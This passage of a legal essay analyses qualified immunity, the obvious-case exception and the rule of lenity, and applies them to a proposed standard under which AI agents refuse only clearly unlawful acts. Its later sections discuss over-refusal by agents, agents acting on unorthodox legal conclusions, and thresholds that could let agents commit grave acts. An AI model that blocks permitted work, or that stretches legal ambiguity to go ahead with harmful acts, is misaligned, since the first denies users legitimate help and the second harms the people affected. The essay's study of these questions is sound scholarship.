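The Ninth Circuit has since followed *Zorn* in other cases. In 2020 Shaun Fuhr fired a gun in a Seattle park near the mother of his one-year-old daughter, took the child and ran. After a search of more than half an hour, he came out from behind bushes carrying the girl, and an officer shot and killed him within two seconds. McKeown (2026), in *Fuhr v. City of Seattle*, looked for a precedent about a "noncompliant, fleeing, potentially armed suspect holding a child or potential hostage". She found none, so she granted immunity without deciding whether the shooting was constitutional.

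Judge William Fletcher, dissenting, described Fuhr as walking slowly towards the police with his daughter against his chest and both hands visible and empty. In 1997 the Ninth Circuit had held that officers may not shoot to kill unless someone poses an immediate threat, and Fletcher thought that was enough without a precedent about children. The two judges disagreed about how narrowly to describe the case, and also about whether Fuhr was dangerous at that moment. If he was, even Fletcher's general rule would not have prohibited the shooting.

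McKeown relied on a combination of facts: Fuhr had fired a gun, run away, ignored orders and kept hold of the baby. Reading precedent this way makes a match very hard to find. If ten facts about an arrest can each be present or absent, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and courts will never rule on most of them.

The Ninth Circuit's *Smith v. Olvera*, an unpublished decision from July 2026, raises the same difficulty. An officer hit James Smith with a baton after a six-minute car chase, breaking his arm. The judges agreed that a jury could find that Smith had raised his hands and was not resisting, and that the officer had also hit him in the head. But Smith had conceded that the officer could reasonably have believed Smith had a weapon. The majority granted the officer immunity because, in the cases Smith cited, police had not thought the suspects were armed. The dissenting judge replied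 that the court had held "over and over" that possessing a weapon does not by itself justify deadly force. Existing cases dealt separately with beating someone who has surrendered and with using deadly force on someone merely because he is armed, but the majority wanted a case that came closer to combining both facts.

Some plaintiffs have still won since *Zorn*. The State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026) describes *Steger v. Willis*, in which the Sixth Circuit denied immunity in July to an officer accused of using force on an unresisting man on a front porch. The State Bar also summarises *Aaron v. King*, in which the same court granted immunity in April because the plaintiff cited no similar case about someone who resisted handcuffing. Police1's *SCOTUS declines to block use of force lawsuit against former LAPD officer* (2026) reports that in June the Supreme Court left in place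 a ruling that a jury could decide whether an officer's last two shots at a man with a knife were excessive.

These are only a few cases, and some might have ended the same way without *Zorn*, because the Court had long been asking for specific precedents. *Zorn* may have a more lasting effect on how judges see the risk of being overturned. Harawa argues in *Supreme Court summarily closes the courthouse doors again* that when the justices reverse without full briefing, and nearly always in favour of officials, lower courts learn that ruling for officials is safer.

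Lawyers for officers are already using *Zorn* to challenge even fairly concrete descriptions of the facts. In a September *Reply Brief* (2026) to the Supreme Court, a police officer named Shelby accepted for the purposes of the appeal that Crutcher, the man she shot, had his hands raised and no weapon within reach. Her lawyers still objected that the appeals court had reduced the facts to the labels "unarmed" and "nonthreatening" and left out the surrounding circumstances.

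### Obvious cases

The main exception to the need for a similar precedent is the obvious case, where a violation is so plain that the law counts as clearly established without one. In *United States v. Lanier* (1997), the Supreme Court borrowed an earlier judge's example of welfare officials who sell foster children into slavery. No court has ever had to rule on such a case, but the officials would not get immunity just because theirs was the first.

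The leading decision is *Hope v. Pelzer* (2002). Guards at an Alabama prison handcuffed Larry Hope to a hitching post, once for seven hours in the sun without a shirt. That day they gave him water once or twice and no toilet breaks, and one guard taunted him about his thirst. The Eleventh Circuit held that this violated the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment, but granted the guards immunity because no precedent had "materially similar" facts. The Supreme Court reversed 6–3, holding that a general rule can apply "with obvious clarity to the specific conduct in question" even if no court has ruled on that conduct.

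The Court in *Hope* also had fairly close precedents, so the case is not a pure example. A 1974 decision binding in Alabama had condemned handcuffing prisoners to fences and cell bars for long periods. The Court also mentioned a state prison regulation and a warning from the federal Justice Department, although state rules do not normally count as clearly established law.

In *Taylor v. Riojas* (2020), the Court went further. Texas prison officers had kept Trent Taylor in a cell covered almost from floor to ceiling in human faeces. He did not eat or drink for nearly four days because he feared contamination. They then moved him to a very cold cell with a blocked drain, where he slept naked in sewage. The Fifth Circuit granted the officers immunity because earlier cases had clearly forbidden keeping prisoners in such filth for months, but Taylor had spent only six days in it. The Supreme Court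 reversed without hearing argument, and only Justice Thomas dissented. The majority said that no reasonable officer could have thought these conditions permissible, and noted that there was no evidence that an emergency had forced the officers to keep him in them.

Some lawyers hoped that *Taylor* had made obvious cases easier to win. *Orders from Monday* reads *Zorn* as evidence that the Court is not relaxing the test. A later prison case suggests this more strongly.

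In November 2017, officers at a prison in Green Bay, Wisconsin, kept Antonio Smith naked in a cell for 23 hours. He was on a hunger strike and had refused to go for a medical check. A vent blew in outside air that ranged from 25 to 57 degrees Fahrenheit (about −4 to 14 °C). He asked for clothes and bedding and got neither. One officer told him he could have a smock if he agreed to future checks. The Seventh Circuit held that a jury could find this unconstitutional, but it granted immunity because it had never condemned that range of temperatures for that length of time "on closely analogous facts".

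The Supreme Court declined to hear *Smith v. Kind* in June 2026. Sotomayor (2026) dissented, pointing out that in 1991 the Court had used a cold cell at night without blankets as an example of an unconstitutional condition. The Seventh Circuit itself had let a prisoner sue over being left naked for five days in a cell with cool air blowing in. She thought the earlier cases together settled the question, even if none matched it exactly. *Scales of Justice*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, compares Smith's treatment to a set of "particularly egregious facts", a phrase the Court used in *Taylor*.

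The officials' *Brief in Opposition* (2026) replied that staff had difficult decisions to make about a man fifty days into a dangerous hunger strike. This may explain why they took him out of his cell for a medical assessment, but it hardly explains why they left him naked in the cold afterwards. The Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case does not mean that it agreed with the lower court's decision. Still, the officials kept their immunity on facts that are hard to tell apart from those in *Taylor*.

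### Can a judge know when a case is obvious?

In *Ramirez v. Guadarrama* (2021), police in Arlington, Texas, found Gabriel Olivas in a bedroom, soaked in gasoline and threatening to set himself on fire. According to his family's complaint, one officer warned the others that a Taser would ignite him. Two officers fired their Tasers anyway. Olivas caught fire and died, and the house burned down. The Fifth Circuit held that the officers had acted reasonably, and therefore lawfully, in a situation with no good options. Judge Don Willett, who wanted the full court to rehear the case, thought the violation was obvious because the officers had set Olivas on fire to stop him from doing it himself. Three Supreme Court justices would also have let the family's lawsuit continue.

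*Jessop v. City of Fresno* (2019) involved a much simpler act. Two businessmen claimed that police officers with a search warrant had seized about $275,000 in cash and rare coins, recorded only about $50,000, and kept the rest. The Ninth Circuit granted the officers immunity because no binding precedent had held that stealing property seized under a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Other appeals courts had disagreed with one another, since some judges think a seizure ends once the police have taken the property. The panel acknowledged that the officers should have known that stealing was wrong, but it declined to treat the case as an obvious one.

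The officers must have known that theft was illegal. The doubt was about which law the theft broke, and that matters for anyone using the test for another purpose. An agent that follows all law, including criminal law, would have a clear duty to refuse to help with the theft.

Arrests can raise similar disputes. Police in Laredo, Texas, arrested Priscilla Villarreal, a journalist who publishes on Facebook, for asking an officer to confirm details of two stories. They relied on a state law that, she says, nobody had enforced in 23 years. Howe reports that a Fifth Circuit panel ruled for her, but the full court granted immunity 9–7, then 10–5 when it reconsidered. Texas argued that a right to "just ask questions" was defined too generally. When the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, Sotomayor wrote that the violation "should be obvious", but no other justice joined her.

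A violation can count as obvious even if judges disagree about it. In both *Hope* and *Taylor*, the Supreme Court found an obvious violation after an appeals court had found the law unclear. The Court must therefore think that judges can miss what every reasonable prison officer would see.

The Court has not replaced agreement with any other measure. It has used phrases such as "obvious clarity" and "extreme circumstances", which only restate the conclusion. A rule based on what *Hope* and *Taylor* have in common would be workable, but it would not explain why Smith lost his case in Wisconsin. In all three cases, the victims were prisoners, the treatment lasted for hours or days, and the officers had time to stop and no pressing reason to continue. Judges have no stated rule for deciding when a case is obvious, though most would presumably agree about the foster children.

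### General principles in habeas cases

The phrase "clearly established" also appears in a 1996 statute on federal habeas review, in which federal courts check whether a state is holding a prisoner lawfully. If a state court has already rejected the prisoner's claim, a federal court can usually help only if that decision was contrary to "clearly established Federal law" or applied such law unreasonably. Only the Supreme Court's holdings count as clearly established law under the statute.

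In *Andrew v. White* (2025), the Supreme Court accepted a very general principle as clearly established. An Oklahoma jury had convicted Brenda Andrew of murdering her husband and sentenced her to death. The prosecution had spent much of the trial on her sex life, her clothes and her failings as a mother. Andrew relied on *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), a case about letting juries hear how a murder affected the victim's family. In *Payne*, the Court had said that the Constitution forbids evidence so unduly prejudicial that it makes a trial fundamentally unfair. The Tenth Circuit did not regard this as a holding, but the Supreme Court said that it was one, and that a general principle can be clearly established law under the statute. It sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether Oklahoma's courts had applied the principle unreasonably.

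In *Andrew*, the Court accepted "evidence must not make a trial fundamentally unfair" as clearly established law. In immunity cases, it has repeatedly rejected "officers must not use excessive force" as too general, although that rule is about as general as the one in *Andrew*.

The difference can be defended because a habeas court asks whether a principle is settled and then, as a separate step, whether any fair-minded judge could have applied it as the state court did. The more general the principle, the more room the state court has at the second step. Qualified immunity has no separate step for doubtful applications, so courts deal with them by requiring a more specific rule at the start. The clear-violation standard could copy the habeas approach. An agent would refuse if a settled principle forbade the act and no fair-minded lawyer could disagree. The agent would not need to find a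 matching case, but someone would still have to decide what a fair-minded lawyer could think.

### Usable guidance and new forms of cruelty

The best argument for specificity is that officials need rules they can use. An officer who knows only that force must be reasonable has to guess what a judge will later think of a particular hold. In *Anderson v. Creighton*, the Supreme Court worried that without specificity, plaintiffs could defeat immunity in every case by claiming a violation of a very abstract right.

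This is only partly persuasive, because officers do not remember hundreds of precedents, and many never hear about new ones. They can more easily learn a moderately general rule, such as not to keep their weight on the back of someone lying face down. A rule that depends on the exact position of the suspect's hands gives them less guidance, because they would have to remember more exceptions. Even Wallentine, a former police chief who writes for a police training company, warns officers in *Not Just Wrong — Clearly Wrong* that immunity is "not a substitute for sound tactics or sound judgment".

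The argument for accepting less similar cases is that officials should not escape liability by inventing a new way to hurt someone. Techdirt's *Sotomayor Trashes SCOTUS Majority For Cherry-Picking Qualified Immunity Cases To Reverse* (2026) quotes Judge Willett's complaint that immunity seems to protect officials as long as they were "the first to behave badly". Courts have more chances to rule on ordinary mistakes than on bizarre cruelty, which is rare, so requiring a closely similar case tends to protect the acts that least deserve it.

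The argument for requiring a closely similar earlier case is strongest when an officer must act quickly, as when chasing an armed man. It is weakest when officers have time to think, like those who had 23 hours to reconsider leaving a prisoner naked in the cold. The Court could take up Justice Thomas's question about officials who have time to plan, and require similar cases only for hurried decisions, but it has not done so.

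Even then, judges would have to decide which differences matter. The most sensible method is probably to ask why the earlier act was unlawful and consider only the facts that bear on that reason. In Roy Scott's case, handcuffs seem irrelevant to the danger, because an officer's weight can suffocate a man lying face down with or without them. But a man without handcuffs may still be able to fight, which affects how much force the officers needed. Two careful judges could use this method and still disagree about whether *Drummond* gave the officers enough warning.

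## The rule of lenity and how much ambiguity it needs

The rule of lenity depends on how clear a statute is, whereas qualified immunity depends on how clear the earlier cases were. A court applying lenity first interprets the statute with its ordinary tools, such as dictionaries, grammar and the surrounding provisions. If more than one reading remains, the court adopts the one that favours the defendant.

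The Supreme Court's *McBoyle v. United States* (1931) is a standard illustration. A federal court had sentenced McBoyle to three years in prison and a $2,000 fine for transporting an aeroplane from Illinois to Oklahoma, knowing it was stolen. A 1919 statute made it a crime to take a stolen "motor vehicle" across state lines, and defined the term to include cars, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An aeroplane is self-propelled and does not run on rails, so the Court had to decide whether it is a vehicle.

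Justice Holmes accepted that "vehicle" can cover things that fly, since Congress had used it that way in a tariff law. But in everyday speech the word makes people think of something that moves on land, and everything else the statute listed did. Aeroplanes were well known in 1919, when Congress passed the statute, yet nobody mentioned them in the congressional reports or debates. The Court reversed the conviction. Holmes would not extend the statute on a guess that Congress would have chosen broader words if it had thought of aircraft.

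Holmes did not call this lenity. Lawyers then spoke of reading penal statutes strictly, and *A Unified Approach to Lenity* (Shadgett, 2022) traces the modern name to a 1958 decision. Holmes also wrote that it was "impossible" to read the list as including aeroplanes. If so, the statute was not really ambiguous, and he hardly needed the rule to decide what became its most famous example.

### Why courts favour the defendant

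One reason for lenity is fair notice. Holmes admitted that criminals are unlikely to study the law before they murder or steal, but he still thought the law should give fair warning in words that ordinary people understand. In a separate opinion in *Wooden v. United States* (2022), Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that most people do not read statutes in their spare time, but he argued that lenity still protects them because it allows the government to punish them only under rules it announced in advance.

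Another reason is that only the legislature may create crimes. In *United States v. Wiltberger* (1820), a sailor faced a manslaughter charge for a killing aboard an American ship on a river in China. Shadgett explains that Congress had outlawed murder on the "high seas, or in any river, haven, basin, or bay", but manslaughter only on the "high seas". Chief Justice John Marshall thought it "extremely improbable" that Congress had intended the difference, but he refused to fill the gap because defining crimes was not a court's job.

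*Wiltberger* shows that lenity can defeat what the legislature wanted, which is awkward for a rule that is supposed to respect the legislature's wishes. Swain, in *An Originalist Case for a Robust Rule of Lenity*, replies that the rule still stops judges from making criminal law. She also cites Justice Scalia's argument that the burden of unclear drafting should fall on the side that can best persuade Congress to fix it. This is a good reply, because prosecutors who lose a case like *Wiltberger* can ask Congress for a new statute and have much more influence there than a sailor in prison.

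Marshall also mentioned "the tenderness of the law for the rights of individuals". In seventeenth-century England, judges had read statutes strictly to spare defendants the death penalty as the number of capital crimes grew. Shadgett thinks this concern for liberty is a weaker basis for the American rule. Deciding what a statute means affects everyone, unlike showing mercy to one defendant.

### Reasonable doubt or grievous ambiguity

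Few judges object to lenity in principle, but judges disagree about how much doubt must remain before a court applies it. Under the reasonable-doubt test, the defendant wins if reasonable doubt about the statute's meaning remains after the court has used the ordinary tools of interpretation. Under the grievous-ambiguity test, the defendant wins only if the court has tried everything that might help and still cannot tell what the statute means.

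The Supreme Court's *Muscarello v. United States* (1998) shows how demanding the second test can be. A federal statute requires at least five years in prison for anyone who "carries a firearm" during and in relation to a drug trafficking crime. Police found a handgun locked in the glove compartment of Muscarello's truck, which he was using to transport marijuana for sale. He argued that people carry a gun only if they have it on them. The majority disagreed, relying on dictionaries, literature and newspapers to show that people also "carry" things in cars. Although the Court split five to four over the ordinary meaning of "carry", the majority did not find the "grievous ambiguity or uncertainty" it required for lenity.

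The word "grievous" comes from *Huddleston v. United States* (1974). Harawa observes in *Reviving lenity* that the Court barely explained the word and did not discuss earlier decisions that had required less ambiguity. Gorsuch adds that the Court had found no ambiguity in the statute, so the remark was not part of the holding.

Gorsuch and Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued about the two tests in *Wooden*. William Wooden had broken into a storage facility one night and burgled ten units, going through the walls between them. Many years later he faced sentencing for illegally possessing a gun. The minimum sentence for that crime was fifteen years if he had at least three earlier convictions for certain crimes committed "on occasions different from one another". All nine justices agreed that the minimum did not apply to him, but they disagreed about why.

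The majority weighed several factors, such as how close together the crimes were in time and place, and concluded that the burglaries had happened on a single occasion. Gorsuch found the factors less conclusive, because each unit held a different person's property and Wooden could have stopped at any wall. Every judge who heard the case before it reached the Supreme Court thought the burglaries happened on separate occasions. Because reasonable people could disagree, Gorsuch would have ruled for Wooden under the rule of lenity. Justice Sotomayor thought the statute clearly favoured Wooden, but she joined the parts of Gorsuch's opinion defending the reasonable-doubt test.

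Gorsuch asked readers to imagine that a sheriff seizes their home under a loosely written statute. In his example, a judge agrees that the statute is ambiguous but lets the sheriff keep the house because the ambiguity is not "grievous", a reason few homeowners would find satisfying.

Kavanaugh replied that ambiguity is "in the eye of the beholder", so a test that is easier to meet would lead to inconsistent decisions. He thought a court that uses all its tools of interpretation can almost always find the best reading, so lenity should "rarely if ever" matter. He shared Gorsuch's concern about fair notice but preferred to address it through *mens rea*, the requirement that prosecutors prove a guilty state of mind. For instance, if someone could not reasonably have expected an act to be illegal, courts could require proof that the person knew it was.

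They also disagreed about what a court should try before turning to lenity. Gorsuch would not let judges use a statute's legislative history or unstated purpose to resolve a doubt against the defendant. Kavanaugh would have them exhaust every tool of interpretation first. A court that consults more material is more likely to resolve the doubt without lenity.

Kavanaugh is right that judges cannot measure ambiguity objectively, but they cannot measure "grievous" ambiguity objectively either. He also assumes that finding the best reading of a statute removes the doubt. A judge may think the harsher reading is somewhat better than the milder one and still have a reasonable doubt about it. In such a case Gorsuch's test favours the defendant, while Kavanaugh's test favours the government and so reduces lenity to a tiebreaker.

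The lower courts have not settled on either test. Harawa reports that every federal appeals court has used both, and that the full Fifth Circuit recently said the Supreme Court does not seem to have chosen between them.

### Disagreement about whether a text is ambiguous

Even judges who agree on a test may disagree about whether there is any ambiguity to apply it to. The Supreme Court's *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024) was about the word "and". Mark Pulsifer had pleaded guilty to distributing methamphetamine and faced at least fifteen years in prison. Under a "safety valve" in federal law, judges can ignore such minimums if a defendant meets five conditions. One concerns criminal history, which federal guidelines measure in points, with more points for longer past sentences. The defendant must "not have":

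- (A) more than four points, leaving out one-point offences,
- (B) a prior three-point offence, and
- (C) a prior two-point violent offence.

Pulsifer had two three-point offences, which gave him A and B but not C. He argued that the provision excluded only people with all three. The government argued that any one of them was enough.

English allows both readings of "not A and B." People who promise not to drink and drive are promising not to combine the two, but a patient who promises not to eat and drink before an operation is promising to do neither.

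Justice Elena Kagan, writing for six justices, accepted that both readings were grammatical but thought only the government's made sense in context. Anyone with a three-point offence and a two-point violent offence already has at least five points, so on Pulsifer's reading condition A would never make a difference. His reading would also help a defendant with several three-point violent offences but no two-point violent offence. Kagan concluded that the two readings "reduce to one", so lenity did not apply.

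Gorsuch dissented, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson. He thought an ordinary reader would take "A, B, and C" to mean all three together, and he pointed out that in earlier cases the government had called this the most natural reading. He also cited an estimate that about 66 per cent of drug offenders would meet the safety valve's conditions on Pulsifer's reading, compared with about 44 per cent on the government's. Gorsuch wrote that if there was a reasonable doubt, "the only permissible answer is one that favors liberty", according to the legal news service Law360.

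Kagan's point about condition A is strong and may well show that the government had the better reading, but it is harder to accept that it ruled out the other one. Before the Supreme Court ruled, three of the seven appeals courts that had decided the question had agreed with Pulsifer. Judges can be wrong about a clear text, but disagreement on this scale should at least suggest ambiguity.

Lenity did not decide *Hewitt v. United States* (2025) either, although the defendants won. *The Future of Criminal Statutory Interpretation* (Hamilton, 2025) describes the case. Prosecutors could once charge someone with several gun offences at the same time and get a minimum of 25 years for each one after the first. Congress reduced this to five years in the First Step Act of 2018. The change also covered older offences "if a sentence for the offense has not been imposed" by the date of the Act. The defendants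 were sentenced before that date, but courts later threw out their sentences. The justices had to decide whether a sentence "has been imposed" if it no longer counts.

Five justices thought not. Justice Jackson compared the defendants to an Olympic athlete, who can say that she "has been awarded" a medal but would say that she "had been" awarded it if officials later took it away. Justice Alito answered for the four dissenters that imposing a sentence is a historical event, and cancelling the sentence does not undo it. He accepted that the grammar "conceivably leaves some room for either reading".

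Hamilton is surprised that a majority that included Gorsuch, Sotomayor and Jackson did not mention lenity. The majority may simply have thought the defendants already had the better reading, and so did not need a tiebreaker.

*Hewitt* fits a longer pattern. Johnson (2025), in *Major-Questions Lenity*, found that for more than ten years the Supreme Court had not relied on lenity as a necessary reason for reading a criminal statute narrowly. The Court still reads many criminal statutes narrowly, but for other reasons. It presumes that Congress requires a guilty state of mind and does not lightly take over matters the states usually handle, and it avoids readings that would make a statute unconstitutionally vague. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), for example, the Court rejected a broad reading of the main federal anti-hacking law because it would have criminalised "a breathtaking amount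 of commonplace computer activity". Defendants can therefore benefit from unclear drafting even when the Court does not rely on lenity.

### What lenity and qualified immunity have in common

In *United States v. Lanier* (1997), the Supreme Court compared the clearly established test to criminal law's fair warning requirement, drawing on older cases about what is now 18 U.S.C. § 242. As Baude explains, that criminal statute punishes officials who wilfully violate someone's constitutional rights. The Constitution is short and general, so officials often cannot tell from its text what is forbidden, and courts keep changing their interpretations of it.

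The Court first dealt with this problem in *Screws v. United States* (1945), in which three Georgia officials had beaten a handcuffed man to death. The main opinion saved the statute from being too vague by reading it to cover only officials who meant to violate a right that was already "definite by decision or other rule of law". This standard is close to the clearly established test, and it came more than twenty years before *Pierson v. Ray*.

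*Lanier* was also a prosecution under § 242. The Court listed three protections for criminal defendants: courts refuse to enforce statutes that are too vague, read ambiguous ones in the defendant's favour, and do not apply surprisingly broad new interpretations to past conduct. The Court called these "related manifestations of the fair warning requirement". It said qualified immunity adapts the same requirement to civil suits, giving officials the protection that defendants have against vague criminal laws.

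But when a court applies lenity, it narrows the statute for everyone. After *McBoyle*, taking a stolen aeroplane across a state line did not violate the 1919 statute, even if the thief had read the decision and planned the theft around it. Qualified immunity does not change what the law forbids, and a decision granting it can make the prohibition clearer. In *Wilson v. Layne* (1999), the Supreme Court held that police had violated the Fourth Amendment by bringing journalists along on a search of a home, but it granted the officers immunity because the law had been unsettled. Officers who did the same after the decision could expect to pay damages.

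The clear-violation standard is closer to qualified immunity than to lenity in that an act whose legality is unclear may still turn out to be unlawful, even though the agent had no duty to refuse it. Under lenity, the agent would conclude that the statute did not forbid the act at all.

### Baude's case against the comparison

Baude denies that lenity can justify qualified immunity, because § 1983 has no criminal applications. The fact that § 1983 suits are civil would not be enough to rule lenity out. The Supreme Court has applied lenity in civil cases about a firearms tax and a deportation statute, because each law also applied in criminal cases and the same words should not mean two things. But § 1983 only resembles § 242, a separate criminal statute that punishes only wilful violations.

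One could reply, as Gorsuch notes in *Wooden*, that lenity historically covered every law that imposed a penalty, including some fines and forfeitures that lawyers would now call civil. This supports qualified immunity only a little, since damages under § 1983 mainly compensate the victim.

Baude's stronger point is that the Supreme Court treats officials much better than criminal defendants. When appeals courts disagree about a constitutional right, officials can usually rely on the disagreement to avoid paying damages. In *Safford v. Redding* (2009), school officials had strip-searched a thirteen-year-old girl they suspected of having ibuprofen. The Court held the search unconstitutional but granted immunity, partly because so many judges had seen such searches differently. Criminal defendants don't get the same benefit when judges disagree. Baude counts at least seven criminal cases from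 the years before his 2018 article in which the Court ruled for the government without applying lenity, even though a lower court had accepted the defendant's reading.

Two other cases make the contrast clear. In *United States v. Rodgers* (1984), a defendant argued that his own appeals court had interpreted the criminal statute more narrowly. The Supreme Court replied that other appeals courts disagreed, so he could have foreseen that the Court might rule against him. In *Lane v. Franks* (2014), the Court granted immunity to an official who had relied on a mistaken precedent from his own appeals court, even though other appeals courts had ruled correctly.

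Baude concludes that fair notice could support some immunity for officials, but only a modest one like the protection criminal defendants actually get. He is right about the law as the Court has applied it. But Gorsuch treats disagreement among reasonable judges as a reason to apply lenity, so defendants would get more protection if his test prevailed. The Court could then bring lenity and qualified immunity closer together without reducing officials' protection.

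### An agent that applies lenity

Suppose the 1919 statute were still in force, and a freight company used an AI agent to arrange deliveries. A customer wants to send a hovercraft to another state, and his emails clearly show that it is stolen. The agent has to decide whether a hovercraft is a "self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". A hovercraft can travel over land, but it floats on a cushion of air and is often used over water.

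Under the reasonable-doubt test, the agent would consider the statute's wording, the other items on the list and Holmes's remarks about vehicles that run on land. It would probably find that reasonable people could disagree and conclude that the statute does not cover hovercraft. The statute would then give it no duty to refuse.

Under the grievous-ambiguity test, the agent would keep interpreting the statute. Congress presumably wanted to stop thieves from escaping the local police by crossing a state line, which is as easy to do with a hovercraft on a lorry as with a car. The definition is also broad and excludes only things that run on rails. The agent would probably decide that the better reading includes hovercraft, and refuse. It would go ahead only if it still could not choose between the readings. The choice of test would make no difference for a stolen car, which the statute plainly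 covers, or for a stolen aeroplane, which *McBoyle* excludes.

The reasonable-doubt test therefore comes close to the clear-violation standard. The grievous-ambiguity test from *Muscarello* is much closer to a rule of refusing whenever an act is more likely than not to be unlawful. A developer who used it to build an agent meant to refuse only clear violations would get one that refuses more often than intended.

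The agent should not ship the hovercraft under either test, because other laws forbid dealing in stolen goods. The modern cases are similar. Muscarello, Wooden, Pulsifer and Hewitt had all committed crimes on any reading of the disputed statutes, and the justices were arguing about how long the defendants had to spend in prison. An agent can refuse to help someone sell marijuana from a truck without knowing what "carries a firearm" means. The choice of test matters most when only a single doubtful statute might make an act illegal, as can happen when the anti-hacking law in *Van Buren* is applied to ordinary uses of a computer.

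In those cases, an agent that reads the statute leniently could expose its principal to criminal liability. A court does not have to accept the agent's reading, and *Rodgers* shows that even a favourable appeals court precedent may not protect a defendant. An agent that predicts court decisions would also have to predict which test the court will use, and it could find precedents for both tests in every federal appeals court.

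## What "clear" means and whether readers agree on it

Judges who apply lenity or qualified immunity have to decide whether the law is clear, but they rarely explain what they mean by "clear." A judge who calls a statute clear may mean that she has no doubt about how to read it, or that other people would read it the same way.

### Certainty and predictability

The legal scholar Richard Re distinguishes two kinds of clarity. Clarity as certainty depends on how confident the deciding court is of the right answer, given everything it knows when it rules. Clarity as predictability depends on whether other people, such as police officers, lower-court judges or members of the public, would have reached the same answer given what they knew when they had to act.

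Being certain of a legal answer and expecting others to agree usually go together, since people who find a question easy tend to expect that others will too. But suppose a state bans the sale of certain pesticides, with an exemption that refers to another statute. The legislature has amended that statute twice, and a transitional provision determines which amendment applies. A judge works on this for a week and becomes certain that a company's sale was illegal. If a hundred competent lawyers had each spent an afternoon on the question before the sale, 55 would have called it illegal and 45 legal. Although the judge is certain, nobody could have counted on other lawyers to agree with her.

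The opposite can happen too. Suppose a thirty-year-old appeals court decision says that the ban covers pesticides sold in bulk, and every lawyer in the state advises clients accordingly. A judge on the state's highest court comes to think the decision is as likely to have misread the statute as to have read it correctly. The judge can still predict what the lawyers will advise without knowing whether the advice is correct.

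Re's real example is a pair of Supreme Court cases. In *Yarborough v. Alvarado* (2004), police had questioned a seventeen-year-old without the warnings they must give to suspects in custody. A state court had not considered his age when it decided that he was not in custody. The Supreme Court, reviewing the case on habeas, held 5–4 that no clearly established law required the state court to consider it. In *J.D.B. v. North Carolina* (2011), the Court held 5–4 that a child's age does matter in deciding whether the child is in custody. Justice Anthony Kennedy was in the majority both times. His votes are consistent if "clearly established" means predictable, because when it decided *Alvarado*, the Court had not yet said that age mattered. The *Alvarado* dissenters thought the existing cases already supported the answer the Court later gave.

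Qualified immunity also depends mainly on predictability, so the Court could hold in *Wilson v. Layne* that bringing journalists on a search was unconstitutional and still grant the officers immunity.

Re thinks each kind of clarity has a typical way of going wrong. People who have made up their minds tend to find their own answer obvious, so a judge looking for certainty may ask only who is right. A judge looking for predictability wants objective evidence that others would have agreed, and the best evidence is an earlier case on the same facts. This tempts courts to demand closer and closer matches. The majority's treatment of *Amnesty America* in *Zorn v. Linton* is consistent with that temptation.

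O'Keefe and colleagues worry about agents that reach radically unorthodox legal conclusions and act on them, and a rule based on predictability would prevent this. But an agent required to refuse only when most lawyers would agree that an act is illegal could still help with the pesticide sale, even if it had done the judge's week of work in a few minutes and was certain that the sale was illegal.

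### How clear is clear enough

Re thinks courts should choose a meaning of "clear" that fits the purpose of the doctrine they are applying, since the word has no single correct legal meaning for them to discover. A finding that the law is clear often decides who wins, so a court needs a reason for it based on that purpose. If lenity exists to give notice, a court should ask what potential offenders, most of whom have no lawyer, could have understood. If judges defer to a government agency because it knows more than they do, they should ask how sure they are of their own view.

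The purpose also affects how much clarity to require. A police officer with seconds to act can reasonably expect more leeway than a senior official with a legal staff. Re suggests that courts might combine the two kinds of clarity in immunity cases, because § 1983 exists to compensate victims as well as to spare officials from surprises. A court could deny immunity whenever it was certain that the official had violated a right, even if the official could cite some cases on the other side. This would help victims, but it would make some officials liable for failing to predict a ruling that many judges had not predicted either.

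Doerfler's *How Clear is “Clear”?* (2023) gives a similar account of statutes. It argues that a "clear" text is one that is clear enough for present purposes, so the required degree of clarity should vary between doctrines. It separates evidence rules from decision rules. An evidence rule governs what a court may consult, for example that it may read the congressional debates only if the text is unclear. A decision rule, such as lenity, determines what a court does if it has consulted everything and still does not know what the statute means. Decision rules are a form of caution, and they make sense only if one kind of mistake is worse than the other.

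The clear-violation standard allows an agent to go ahead when the law is uncertain. This rule depends on the assumption that a needless refusal is usually a worse mistake than an act that turns out to be illegal, which fits website scraping much better than killing.

Courts often find a text less than clear in a high-stakes case when they would have called it unambiguous in a minor one. Doerfler's *High-Stakes Interpretation* (2018) offers the explanation that it is harder to know what a text means when more depends on it. This is kinder to judges than the standard explanation, which is that they are being disingenuous, or at best that good consequences excuse them.

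For example, a cook who remembers that a sauce contains no nuts may say she knows this when she is about to eat it herself. If a guest has a severe nut allergy, she will check the label, and she would probably no longer say she knew. Her memory is as good as before, but a mistake would be much worse.

Requiring more proof that the law is clear whenever the matter is more serious would be dangerous if applied carelessly to AI agents. "Clearly unlawful" would be hardest to establish for the gravest acts, so agents would have the most freedom to commit them. The proof required should depend on the harm of wrongly treating an act as unlawful. Wrongly refusing to kill someone usually does little harm, so modest evidence of illegality should be enough to count as clear. But it would be strange to call a killing "clearly unlawful" because it had a 5 per cent chance of being illegal. Developers would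 do better to set different thresholds for different kinds of harm than to use the word "clear" for all of them.

### Clarity as a number

In a 2016 book review, two years before he joined the Supreme Court, Brett Kavanaugh complained that judges have no shared threshold for clarity. He asked whether a statute is clear when the arguments favour one reading 60–40, or only when they favour it 80–20. Even if judges agreed on 80–20, he added, they would have no rational way to tell whether a particular text met that threshold. He recommended that courts rely much less on findings of ambiguity.

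Judges differ widely in how often they report finding statutes ambiguous. Raymond Kethledge, a federal appeals judge, wrote in 2017 that in almost ten years he had never had occasion to find a statute ambiguous. According to Justice Gorsuch, other equally good judges claim to see ambiguity almost everywhere.

Doerfler replies that judges can misjudge or manipulate any threshold. A judge who wants a particular result can overstate a very likely reading as "clear", but can just as easily overstate a somewhat unlikely reading as "more likely than not", so requiring clarity only changes which threshold is in dispute.

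This is a fair answer to the charge of manipulation, but it does not fully answer Kavanaugh. Suppose two honest judges each think there is a 75 per cent chance that a statute forbids an act. One calls a statute clear at 70 per cent and the other at 80, so they reach opposite results even though they agree about the law. If they only had to choose the more likely reading, they would choose the same one, since both would take "more likely than not" to mean more than half. A clarity test therefore lets judges disagree about the threshold as well as the law, though a court could remove the disagreement about the threshold by announcing a number.

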